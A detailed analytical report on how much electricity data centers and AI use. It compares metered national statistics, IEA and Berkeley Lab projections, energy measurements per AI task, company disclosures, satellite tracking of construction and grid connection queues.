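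Even for this series, the CSO has to work out which customers are data centers, because the source data don't mark them. It searches for the names of known operators, reads industry reports, and checks very large customers one by one to find out what business they are in. It could miss a small data center or a server room inside an office building. The series also wouldn't include electricity from a site's own gas generators, because the meter readings cover only what the site takes from the grid.

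Irish households use much more electricity in winter, but data centers' use is steadier and mostly climbs from one quarter to the next. The slowdown that the CSO notes in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 seems to be due to those quarters having fewer days. Data centers used 1,830 gigawatt-hours (thousandths of a TWh) in the last quarter of 2024 and 1,821 in the next, which was two days shorter. Use per day rose slightly, from 19.9 to 20.2 gigawatt-hours.

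### Data services in China and commercial sales in the United States

China's monthly statistics also report electricity use by internet data services, which consumed 89.2 TWh from January to October, 40.8% more than a year earlier, according to the National Energy Administration. That was about 1% of national consumption. The sector added roughly 26 TWh, or 8% of the increase in China's total consumption, while vehicle charging and battery swapping added about 54 TWh, or 17%.

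The category depends on the customer's line of business. A bank's own servers, for instance, probably count under finance, so the true figure for data centers may be higher.

In October, data services supplied 18.9% of the increase in Chinese electricity consumption and vehicle charging supplied 51.2%, according to figures the China Electricity Council gave Zhou. Data services' share more than doubled even though their consumption grew 34.7% that month, slower than over the ten months as a whole. The share rose because the weather and weak heavy industry had made the national increase so small, with households reducing it by an amount equal to 54.4% of the total. The 18.9% share is therefore not evidence that data centers were taking over Chinese demand growth.

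The United States has no national data series on metered electricity use by data centers. The closest substitute is commercial electricity sales, which include offices, shops, schools and hospitals as well as most data centers. Commercial sales rose by 23.7 TWh, or 3.3%, in the first half of 2026, according to the EIA's monthly tables. Total sales also rose by 23.7 TWh, because a small drop in residential use offset a small increase in industrial use. Hotter weather raised household use in July and August, and the commercial share of the increase fell to about 70% for the first eight months.

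Data centers are a likely cause of the growth in commercial sales, which were flat before the pandemic, at 1,367 TWh in 2016 and 1,361 TWh in 2019, but reached 1,493 TWh in 2025. Offices and shops alone probably would not have caused that increase. But the sales data can't show how much of it came from data centers, since falling use in some commercial buildings could hide part of their growth, and electric vehicle chargers or a hot summer could add to the total.

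In September, the EIA (2026) expected the region that includes Texas to account for the largest share of US electricity sales growth, even though Texas had paused grid connections for new data center projects. The agency named data centers and manufacturing as the main causes of growth nationally. Monthly figures for single states are much noisier. Total sales in Maryland rose 12.8% in August, one of the three fastest rates in the country, but the EIA also recorded 72% more cooling degree days there than a year before. Neither Virginia nor Texas, the states with the largest concentrations of data centers, was in the top three. A better test of data centers' effect would compare commercial sales in Virginia over several years with those in neighboring states that have similar weather and few data centers.

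None of these records show how much electricity AI used. A meter at the edge of a site measures the combined electricity for a chatbot, a video stream, a payroll system and their cooling. Electricity use by Ireland's data centers grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so ordinary cloud computing was evidently enough to produce growth of 30% a year. AI may well account for a larger part of the growth since then, but measuring its share would require records of what the servers were doing, which are held by the companies that run them.

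## Equipment-based estimates of data center electricity use

Few countries meter data centers separately, so analysts calculate worldwide totals by estimating how many servers are running and how much power each one draws, then adding the electricity used for cooling. The IEA used this kind of model to produce its figure of 485 TWh for 2025. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government-funded research center, used a similar model for the most detailed estimate of US use. The two organizations' US estimates for 2024 are nearly the same, but the laboratory's projection for 2030 is about 50% higher than the IEA's.

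### From servers to terawatt-hours

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, describe the Berkeley Lab method as a chain of calculations:

1. Count the servers in use. Start with last year's number, add the servers shipped this year and subtract those that owners retired. The model gives every server of a given type the same lifetime, so if that is five years, this year's retirements equal the shipments of five years ago.
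2. Estimate the average power of each server. Servers draw some power even when idle. Average power is working power times utilization, plus idle power times the rest of the year. Utilization here means how hard the server works on average, as a share of its maximum.
3. Multiply the number of servers by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year.
4. Multiply the result by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total electricity use to the use of its computing equipment alone.

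The analysts repeat this calculation for each type of server and site, include storage and network equipment, and add up the results. They have to treat types of site separately because PUE varies widely between them. The IEA gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best very large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older sites or those that companies run for themselves. A server that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year therefore adds 11 to 12 megawatt-hours to the total at the first kind of site and 15 to 17 at the second.

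As an example with invented numbers, suppose manufacturers ship 100,000 AI servers a year and each lasts five years, so 500,000 are running. Each draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. At 20% utilization, average power is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.2 kilowatts. Together the servers draw 1.6 gigawatts, or 14.0 TWh over a year, and a PUE of 1.2 raises the total to 16.8 TWh.

| | Servers in use | Average power (kW) | Total (TWh) | Change |
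|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 500,000 | 3.2 | 16.8 | – |
| Utilization of 30% | 500,000 | 3.8 | 20.0 | +19% |
| Utilization of 30% and idle power of 3 kW | 500,000 | 4.5 | 23.7 | +41% |
| Lifetime of four years | 400,000 | 3.2 | 13.5 | −20% |

Raising utilization by half adds only 19% to electricity use, because half of the original total came from idle power. Shortening server lifetimes lowers electricity use in this example because shipments stay fixed, so fewer machines are running. If owners bought extra servers to replace the ones that failed, electricity use wouldn't fall.

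Smith and colleagues also hold shipments fixed, reasoning that buyers have already allowed for how long they expect the chips to last. Cutting the lifetime of AI servers from five years to four lowers their estimate for 2030 by 9%. The effect is smaller than in the example, partly because most AI servers running in 2030 would be fairly new, and partly because the total includes a lot of other equipment.

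### How reliable the inputs are

Nobody has a full count of AI chips, so market research firms estimate manufacturers' revenue from them and divide it by estimated selling prices. Estimating is especially hard for the custom chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, because the companies rarely disclose how many they install.

The IEA takes its shipment data from the market research firm Omdia. Berkeley Lab relies mainly on another firm, IDC, but uses Omdia for details such as the number of chips in each server. Because both estimates use Omdia's data, agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

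The shipment forecasts have also changed, and Smith and colleagues found that expected shipments of AI chips in 2030 fell by as much as half across successive releases. Expected revenue rose over part of the same period. The market was shifting to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips, so a chip count alone would have been misleading about electricity use.

Utilization is harder to estimate than shipments. In its previous report, from 2024, Berkeley Lab assumed that AI servers answering users' requests ran at 40% of their maximum on average. Industry experts then told the researchers that this was much too high, because operators install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many underused the rest of the time. In the new report, the researchers assume a level that reaches only 20% in 2030. For servers training new models, which can run day and night, they assume 80%. They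 acknowledge that they have no measurements to confirm the figure for users' requests.

In measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, idle servers drew 20% of their rated maximum power. Some experts suggested that the figure could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers, however, because operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster. A hardware designer at a large chip company supported the 20% figure but couldn't say how customers use the machines after delivery.

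Setting both idle power and utilization at 30% raised the researchers' 2030 estimate by 21%, from 649 to 782 TWh, more than any other single change they tried. The number of servers and the grid capacity the sites would need stayed the same. Even a perfect count of servers and buildings would therefore leave a wide range of estimates for electricity use.

The estimates can be only partly checked against company reports. The IEA found that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than in 2023. That is about a quarter of its worldwide estimate for data centers, and the agency had to work out Amazon's share from the company's water figures. None of the four had published figures for 2025 when the IEA wrote its April 2026 report, so the 17% growth it gives for that year could not be checked in this way.

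Metered electricity use in China provides another partial check. The national figures for internet data services imply about 75 TWh in all of 2025, while the IEA's 2025 projections imply that Chinese data centers were already using about 100 TWh in 2024. The national figures probably count servers that banks and other companies run for themselves under other categories, but those servers would have to use a lot of electricity to account for the whole gap.

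### The IEA's totals and AI's part in them

In its April 2026 report, the IEA projects that data center electricity use will grow from about 415 TWh in 2024 to about 950 TWh in 2030. It expects use at AI-focused data centers to more than triple between 2025 and 2030, to around 465 TWh. In slides from June, it projects that use at conventional data centers will grow by 40% over the same period.

These figures also imply a rough estimate of how much electricity AI-focused data centers used in 2025. If they use 465 of the 950 TWh in 2030, conventional sites will use the other 485 TWh, which happens to equal the 2025 total for all data centers. If that 485 TWh reflects 40% growth since 2025, conventional sites used about 345 TWh in 2025, which leaves about 140 TWh for AI-focused ones. The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused sites grew 50% in 2025, so they used about 93 TWh in 2024.

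| | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers | about 95 | about 140 | 465 |
| Conventional data centers | about 320 | about 345 | 485 |
| All data centers | 415 | 485 | 950 |

On these numbers, AI-focused sites accounted for about 45 TWh of the 70 TWh increase in 2025, or roughly two-thirds. Conventional sites still used more than twice as much electricity as AI-focused ones, and their use grew by about 7%, faster than world electricity demand.

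Shipments of AI chips are the main driver of the projection, and the IEA expects them to be 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025. The agency also assumes large efficiency improvements. It kept its central projection for 2030 close to the previous year's, despite much higher spending on data centers, because it expects equipment shortages and slow grid connections to hold back construction.

The IEA treats the years after 2030 as much less certain. *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of its April 2025 report, gives cases for 2035 that range from about 700 TWh, if AI adoption disappoints and local constraints delay construction, to more than 1,700 TWh, if adoption is strong and supply problems ease. In its April 2026 report, the IEA keeps the same set of cases but expects them to diverge later.

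### Berkeley Lab's estimate for the United States

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They expect use to grow 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 302 TWh. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range from 521 TWh if all the low assumptions are combined to 843 TWh if all the high ones are.

The IEA's 2025 report implies about 185 TWh for 2024, very close to Berkeley Lab's figure, but only about 425 TWh for 2030. Since the methods are similar, Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. Their data run to late 2025, months after the IEA published its US projection in April.

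Newer data can't be the whole explanation, because the IEA barely changed its worldwide projection in its April 2026 update. If US data centers used 649 TWh in 2030, only 300 of the IEA's 950 TWh would remain for all other countries. Those countries already used about 230 TWh in 2024, and the IEA's 2025 report projects that China alone will add 175 TWh by 2030, so at least one of the projections must be substantially wrong.

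Berkeley Lab's figure may be too high because it counts all custom AI chips as installed in the United States. IDC estimates only global shipments of these chips, and Google, for example, also rents out its chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Partly to allow for this, the researchers tested a case with 15% fewer AI chips. Estimated electricity use in 2030 was then 578 TWh, still about a third more than the IEA expects.

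Other forecasts don't settle which figure is right. Smith and colleagues report that the Electric Power Research Institute, a US nonprofit research organization, forecasts 390 to 800 TWh for 2030, a range that includes both figures. They also find that their own estimate is close to a 2024 estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey.

The metered data for 2026 give some reason to doubt the higher path. Growth of 29% would add about 68 TWh this year, or 45 TWh over eight months if spread evenly. US commercial electricity sales, which include those to most data centers, rose by about 39 TWh from January to August. Some data centers count as industrial customers and some generate their own power, so 45 TWh is possible. But that would mean other commercial customers' use stayed roughly flat or fell, despite a hot summer. Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2026 looks somewhat high, although eight months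 of sales can't show what will happen by 2030.

### Cryptocurrency, small server rooms and AI

Published figures for data centers can also differ because they cover different things. Berkeley Lab leaves out cryptocurrency mining, which uses large halls of computers but has little to do with AI. The IEA's description of data center equipment does not list mining machines, so its totals probably leave them out too. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* reports that the EIA attributes rising US demand mostly to data centers serving "AI and cryptocurrencies". A share of growth based on that statement would not be comparable with one based on Berkeley Lab's figures.

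Even estimates with the same coverage change between editions. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives Berkeley Lab's 2024 estimate of 176 TWh for US data centers in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency. Berkeley Lab's new report implies about 168 TWh for 2023, based on its growth rate of 14% between 2023 and 2024. The estimate fell mainly because market researchers lowered their counts of AI chips shipped and the laboratory changed its assumptions about power use.

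An estimate based on all servers shipped includes small server rooms, which a list of commercial data centers can easily miss. The EIA instead models servers by the type of commercial building they are in. According to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026), a reprint of an EIA article, the agency expects server electricity use to grow more in standalone data centers than in all other server rooms combined. Counting small rooms therefore matters more for estimating current use than for forecasting growth.

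The EIA's figures cover only servers, not cooling or other equipment, and reach 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. Berkeley Lab's shares by equipment type imply that US servers will use about 425 TWh in 2030, roughly the level that the EIA's low case reaches 20 years later. Both figures are for servers alone, so the two sources disagree about growth.

The IEA counts AI's electricity use by building and Berkeley Lab by server. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centers will use 49% of the world's data center electricity in 2030, including for cooling. Berkeley Lab projects that AI servers will use 55% of the US total, before adding any share of cooling, storage or networks. In an older IEA breakdown by equipment, AI servers account for almost half of the growth in data center electricity use from 2024 to 2030 and conventional servers for around 20%, with cooling and other equipment making up the rest.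 Dividing the rest between AI and conventional servers in proportion to their growth would raise AI's share to about 70%. AI therefore accounts for half to two-thirds or more of the growth, depending on what the estimate includes.

### The share of world demand growth

Data centers supplied about 8% of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, and AI-focused ones alone supplied about 5%.

Estimating data centers' share of the demand growth forecast for 2026 and 2027 requires an assumption about how their electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The simplest assumption is that it grows by the same percentage each year, which would be 14.4%.

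| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center use (TWh) | 485 | 555 | 635 |
| Added by data centers (TWh) | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Added by all uses (TWh) | 830 | 1,030 | 1,100 |
| Data centers' share of growth | 8% | 7% | 7% |

On this path, data centers account for about 150 TWh of the 2,100 TWh of growth forecast for the two years, or 7%. They account for almost none of the acceleration in 2026 because they contribute about a quarter of a percentage point to world demand growth that year, the same as in 2025.

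The steady path is an assumption, and data center use could grow faster at first. If it instead rose by an equal amount each year, it would add 93 TWh annually. That would be 9% of the forecast growth over two years and about an eighth of the acceleration in 2026.

Berkeley Lab projects that US data centers will add about 140 TWh of demand over 2026 and 2027, compared with 65 to 85 TWh on the IEA's numbers. Using the Berkeley Lab figure would raise the worldwide addition from data centers to around 210 TWh, or a tenth of the forecast growth in electricity demand. US data centers would add about 26 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025, enough to explain about 0.1 of the 0.6 percentage points of acceleration. Other uses would therefore account for most of the acceleration, even though the Berkeley Lab estimate looks somewhat high.

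For the longer period to 2030, the IEA puts data centers' share of world growth at slightly less than 10%.

### Why the share is so much larger in the United States

The IEA attributes around 50% of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025 to data centers. The United States made up only about a tenth of world growth that year, so US data centers accounted for about 5% of world growth and data centers elsewhere for the other 3%. Outside the United States, data centers accounted for roughly 30 of the 750 TWh of growth in demand.

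As with countries, data centers' share of growth in electricity demand is their share of consumption times their own growth rate, divided by the growth rate of total demand. Worldwide, data centers used about 1.5% of electricity in 2024. Their use grew by 17% in 2025 while total demand grew by 3%, so they accounted for about 8.5% of the growth. In the United States, Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers used 4.7% of electricity and that their use grew by 22%. Total US demand grew by about 2%, so data centers accounted for about 52% of the growth. Data center use grew only slightly faster in the United States than worldwide. Most of the difference comes from data centers' starting share, which was three times as large in the United States, and from slower growth in total US demand.

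Data centers account for a smaller share of electricity demand in China, where total demand is growing much faster. The IEA projected that their electricity use there would rise by 175 TWh from 2024 to 2030, nearly three-quarters of the increase it projected for the United States. Judging by the agency's February 2026 forecast, that would be only about 6% of the growth in Chinese electricity demand over the same years. In Japan, the IEA expected data centers to add only about 15 TWh by 2030, but it says this would be more than half of the country's growth in demand because other uses are barely increasing.

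Data centers' share of US demand growth depends heavily on how much other uses are expected to grow. The IEA expects total US demand to rise by more than 420 TWh from 2025 to 2030, with data centers supplying about half of the increase. Berkeley Lab projects that data centers will add much more, 457 TWh from 2024 to 2030, but calculates that this would be only 33% of US growth. For other uses, it relies on forecasts from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grids. Those forecasts imply that other uses will add 926 TWh, far more than the IEA expects from all uses together. Recent growth of around 2% a year suggests that the grid forecasts are too high. If so, data centers' share would be larger than 33% even if data centers used no more electricity than Berkeley Lab projects.

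## Measurements of the energy used per AI task

A short text reply from a commercial chatbot uses about a quarter to a third of a watt-hour, roughly what a 100-watt television uses in ten seconds. Generating a short video can use hundreds of times as much. So can a programming job given to an AI agent, which is a program that calls an AI model repeatedly and uses tools, such as running code, until it finishes the job. Measurements like these show how much electricity particular kinds of AI tasks use, which a data center's meter can't show. They aren't enough to calculate AI's total electricity use, because companies don't publish how many tasks of each kind their models perform.

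### How researchers measure energy per task

The basic method is to measure the equipment's average power draw, multiply it by the length of the measurement period, and divide by the number of requests processed in that period. If a server averages 1,400 watts for an hour and processes 5,000 requests, it uses 0.28 watt-hours (Wh) per request.

The energy measured per AI task depends on which equipment the researchers count. AI chips have built-in power sensors, so many studies read only those. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used sensors for the whole server, which cover its processors, memory, fans and power supply. Readings from the chips alone missed 41–45% of the server's energy. Neither kind of reading includes the energy used to cool the building or to run spare servers waiting for requests.

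The energy used per request also depends on how busy the chips are. Commercial services process many requests together (batching), so the requests share much of the energy. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models in *Where Do the Joules Go?* and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token (a word or part of a word) to between a third and a fifth of what smaller batches used. A laboratory test that sends one request at a time can therefore greatly overstate the energy a busy service uses per request.

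### Google's study of Gemini prompts

The most complete measurement of a commercial service comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the company's records of the machines that run its Gemini assistant. They multiplied each machine's power by the hours it was assigned to a model, added cooling and other overhead, and divided by the number of prompts. They estimated that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025.

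| Equipment counted | Energy per median prompt (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | 100% |

A narrower method, which counted only working chips in the most efficient tenth of data centers, gave 0.10 Wh for the same service in the same month. Both figures leave out training, outside networks and users' devices.

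Energy per prompt also depends on the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) gives Google's average PUE as 1.09, against 1.54 in an industry survey. At a PUE of 1.54, a prompt run on the same servers would use about 0.34 Wh in total.

Other estimates for simple replies are similar. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusted them all to cover servers and cooling. Estimates for short chat replies ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, but the five for standard commercial chatbots fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Most of the disagreement came from differences in model size and method.

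Multiplying a median by the number of prompts underestimates total energy use when a few very demanding prompts pull up the average. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to limit the influence of those prompts, but a total has to include them. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modeled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the energy. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts that users typed missed about 70% of the electricity, partly because one prompt can trigger further model calls that the user never sees. These percentages depend on the mix of tasks they assumed. Even with the hidden calls, AI use at a university with 20,000 students took only about 17 megawatt-hours a year in their model, roughly as much as two households use.

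### Reasoning, video and agents

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Chung and colleagues found that solving a problem with reasoning took 25 times as much chip energy as an ordinary chat reply (1.3 Wh compared with 0.05 Wh). The reasoning answers were about ten times as long, and long answers fill the chips' memory, so the chips can process fewer requests at once.

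That comparison changes both the task and the reasoning setting. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave models the same questions with reasoning off and on. Across 44 such pairs, reasoning raised energy use about 3.7-fold. Hard questions probably account for much of the rest of the 25-fold gap, since models tend to write long answers to them even without reasoning.

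Video uses far more energy. Chung and colleagues tested models that anyone can download and measured 7 to 322 Wh per clip, counting only the energy used by the chips. Clips with higher resolutions and more frames used more. According to Bahi, no company has published measurements for its leading closed video or agent systems.

Luo and colleagues measured the energy an AI agent used on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. Each task used an average of 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), equal to about 35 minutes of work at the server's average draw of 1,406 watts. While the agent ran tools, the AI chips' power fell from around 800 watts to 150, but the processors stayed active.

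Luo and colleagues ran one agent at a time, so a commercial service that handles many requests together would probably need much less energy to run the same model. Per token, the agent used 63 times as much energy as the same server used when answering many chat requests at once, which is called batching. Math problems run one at a time, without tools, used about 32 times as much, so the lack of batching seems to explain most of the difference. Agents can't get the full benefit of batching, though, because their long histories take up memory. The test model was fairly small, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger models generally use more energy per token.

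*AgentStop* (2026) reports a far lower figure for the same set of bugs: about 3 Wh per failed attempt on a consumer device. The model uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, and the attempts took no more than about 10 minutes. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) accounts for failed attempts by dividing the energy of all attempts by the number of tasks completed. If half the attempts fail, the energy per completed task is twice the average energy per attempt.

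| Task | Energy (Wh) | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Servers, idle machines and cooling | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | Server and cooling, mostly modeled | Bahi |
| Short video | 7–322 | AI chips only | Chung and colleagues |
| Failed coding attempt, consumer device | 3 | Part of one device | *AgentStop* |
| Agent task, commercial model | 150 | Estimate from one user's logs | Bahi |
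| Coding task, agent alone on a server | 830 | Whole server, without cooling | Luo and colleagues |

For many videos and agent tasks, these figures support the IEA's statement that newer uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. They suggest that reasoning typically increases energy use by 4 to 25 times.

### From single tasks to terawatt-hours

The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. That is about 0.8% of the 485 TWh that data centers used in 2025. At Google's 0.24 Wh per query, 4 TWh would power nearly 17 trillion queries a year, or five to six a day for every person on Earth. The same number of queries would use about 78 TWh if each needed a reasoning answer at Bahi's 4.7 Wh.

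Suppose people around the world assign AI agents one billion tasks a day. This round number is illustrative, not an estimate of current use.

| Energy per task | Yearly use | Compared with all data centers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Wh | 1.1 TWh | 0.2% |
| 150 Wh | 55 TWh | 11% |
| 830 Wh | 303 TWh | 62% |

At the measured 830 Wh per task, a billion tasks a day would use 303 TWh a year, not counting cooling. If all of that use were new, it would equal about 14% of the growth in world electricity demand that the IEA forecasts for 2026 and 2027. But the range in the table is so wide that a count of agent tasks would be little help in estimating electricity demand without information on the models and how companies run them.

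### Why total use rises while energy per task falls

The IEA says energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Google reports an even faster drop for its median prompt, which used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction in energy per prompt to better models and a further 1.4-fold to keeping machines busier. Newer chips alone save much less energy. Chung and colleagues found that Nvidia's B200 typically used 35% less than the older H100 for text tasks at the same response speed.

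Total electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the average energy per task, and the average can rise even while every kind of task becomes more efficient. If a service answers only simple prompts at 0.24 Wh each, and one request in 100 then becomes an agent task at 150 Wh, the average rises to 1.74 Wh, about seven times as much. Cutting the energy for simple prompts to zero would then save only 14% of the total.

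According to the IEA, electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold, those sites did roughly 15 times as much work. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users over the past year, so work per user would have risen about fivefold. But some of the electricity went to training, and tasks became more demanding, so the number of requests probably grew by less.

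Efficiency could still flatten demand if the amount of AI work grew more slowly. Large savings are possible, since Yang and Armour found that most of the model setups they compared used several times as much energy as another that scored at least as well. But a more efficient model reduces electricity use only if chips sit idle or companies install fewer of them. While chips are scarce, companies will likely give the freed chips other work.

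Google's record is evidence against electricity demand flattening soon. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) says the company's approach is meant to "decouple AI's growth from its associated environmental impact". Google cut its operational emissions by 2% in 2025, helped by clean energy purchases, but its electricity demand grew 37%, which Brandt describes as the largest increase in the company's history.

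The IEA's projections also assume that the amount of AI work will grow faster than efficiency improves. In *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), the agency says the projected growth depends on new uses such as AI agents. If people use agents much less than companies expect, data center demand could fall short of the projection even without further efficiency gains.

### What companies disclose

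Since the IEA's April report, Google and Microsoft have published electricity totals for 2025. Google's data centers used 42 TWh that year, up 38.4%, according to S&P Global (2026). New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* gives the increase as 11.8 TWh. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports that the whole company used 37.0 TWh in the year to June 2025, up 24% from 29.8 TWh.

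Together, the two companies added about 19 TWh, or just over a quarter of the 70 TWh increase the IEA estimates for all data centers in 2025. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's total includes offices and its reporting year began in July 2024. The figures are compatible with the IEA's 17% growth estimate, but confirming it would require data from the many smaller operators.

Neither company's published total separates AI from other work. Google's data centers also run search, YouTube and software for cloud customers. If simple Gemini prompts at 0.24 Wh had caused the whole 11.8 TWh increase, Google would have had to answer about 135 billion more of them every day, or around 16 for each person on Earth. Most of the increase must therefore have come from something else, such as training, more demanding AI tasks or ordinary cloud computing, but Google's totals don't show how much each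 contributed.

Microsoft's growth rates don't separate AI from other uses either. Its electricity use grew fastest, by 33%, in the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The percentage has fallen every year since, although the amount added each year has risen from 4.5 to 7.2 TWh. These totals are consistent with AI either replacing other sources of growth or adding to them.

Leased data centers make companies' electricity totals harder to interpret. Data centers that Microsoft owns and operates used about 16 TWh, or 43% of the company's electricity, and S&P Global notes that Microsoft is leasing more capacity from other firms. Alphabet, Google's parent company, counts electricity for its own equipment in leased data centers, but Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* says Alphabet accounts separately for emissions from overhead electricity at shared sites. Adding up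 company totals could therefore miss some of the electricity used for cooling, or count it twice if the landlord also reports it.

Microsoft publishes electricity use by location for the sites it owns. Those in Dublin used 1.3 TWh, equal to about 17% of the electricity use that Ireland's statistics office recorded for all the country's data centers in 2025, though Microsoft's reporting year overlaps with 2025 by only six months.

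## Evidence from construction, grid requests and equipment orders

By June 2026, companies had asked to connect 438 GW of new load to the Texas grid, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centers made up almost 90% of the requests. Very little of this can affect the IEA's forecast for 2027, because a large data center takes at least a year to build and many of the Texas projects may never be built. Satellite images of construction sites and data on chip supply are better evidence of near-term demand.

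### Satellite images of construction

The IEA used satellite images to track 21 large AI data centers in the United States, each with a planned capacity of 600 megawatts to 5 gigawatts (GW). By early 2026 their combined capacity exceeded 6 GW, about triple the level 18 months earlier. The agency's statement that the capacity of AI data centers "more than tripled" in that time seems to be based on these sites.

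The IEA estimates capacity from finished floor space, so a building counts even if it holds few servers. The sample also covers only part of AI's electricity use. Running at full power all year, 6 GW of capacity would use about 53 TWh, while the IEA's figures imply that all AI-focused data centers used roughly 140 TWh in 2025.

The agency tracked 93 large AI sites for its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 and found that data center capacity had grown tenfold in two years, according to an article on the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). That equals a 5.6-fold rise in 18 months, much faster than the earlier figure. But the samples differ, and sites that were empty land two years ago raise the ratio.

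The research institute Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, permits and satellite images, then counts the cooling units outside each building, according to its *Methodology*. Servers turn electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. The researchers multiply the number of units by the estimated capacity of each and subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. To get the power of the whole site, they multiply the result by its power usage effectiveness at peak, usually 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit.

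Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 1 GW probably has between 0.7 and 1.4 GW. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centers have no visible cooling fans. Trackers also disagree. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

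Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues for using images because they provide a check on permits and company statements that doesn't depend on the developer. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, although the true share could be from 30% to 79%. It lists a planned site only if construction has started and the researchers think the site has a significant chance of completion, which makes it far more useful for a two-year forecast than a list of announcements.

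The tracking suggests that the largest sites won't grow smoothly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, from June, expects no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027. The sites most likely to exceed it should be complete in late 2027 or early 2028, so most of their electricity use will come after the IEA's forecast period. Total demand can still rise in the meantime as companies fill smaller sites.

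The gap between plans and working capacity is clearest at Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Stewart and Cottier (2026) projected in *OpenAI Stargate* that it would have more than 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026. Six more US sites were under construction, so Stargate was well past the announcement stage, unlike a 17 GW data center that Fermi America planned in Amarillo, Texas. In April that project had no tenant or buildings and the company had no chief executive, according to the trade site Energy Central, although it had raised $746 million by selling shares to the public.

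### Requests in grid connection queues

A grid connection queue lists projects whose developers have asked a grid operator to connect them. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, publishes some of the clearest queue figures.

| Date | Requests from large users (GW) | Multiple of the 85 GW record peak |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 | 0.7 |
| April 2025 | 130 | 1.5 |
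| January 2026 | over 230 | 2.7 |
| June 2026 | 438 | 5.2 |

The first three totals come from the IEA and the last from Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. If the data centers in the June queue all ran at full power, they would use about 3,450 TWh a year, which is seven times what all the world's data centers used in 2025 and more than four-fifths of current US electricity use.

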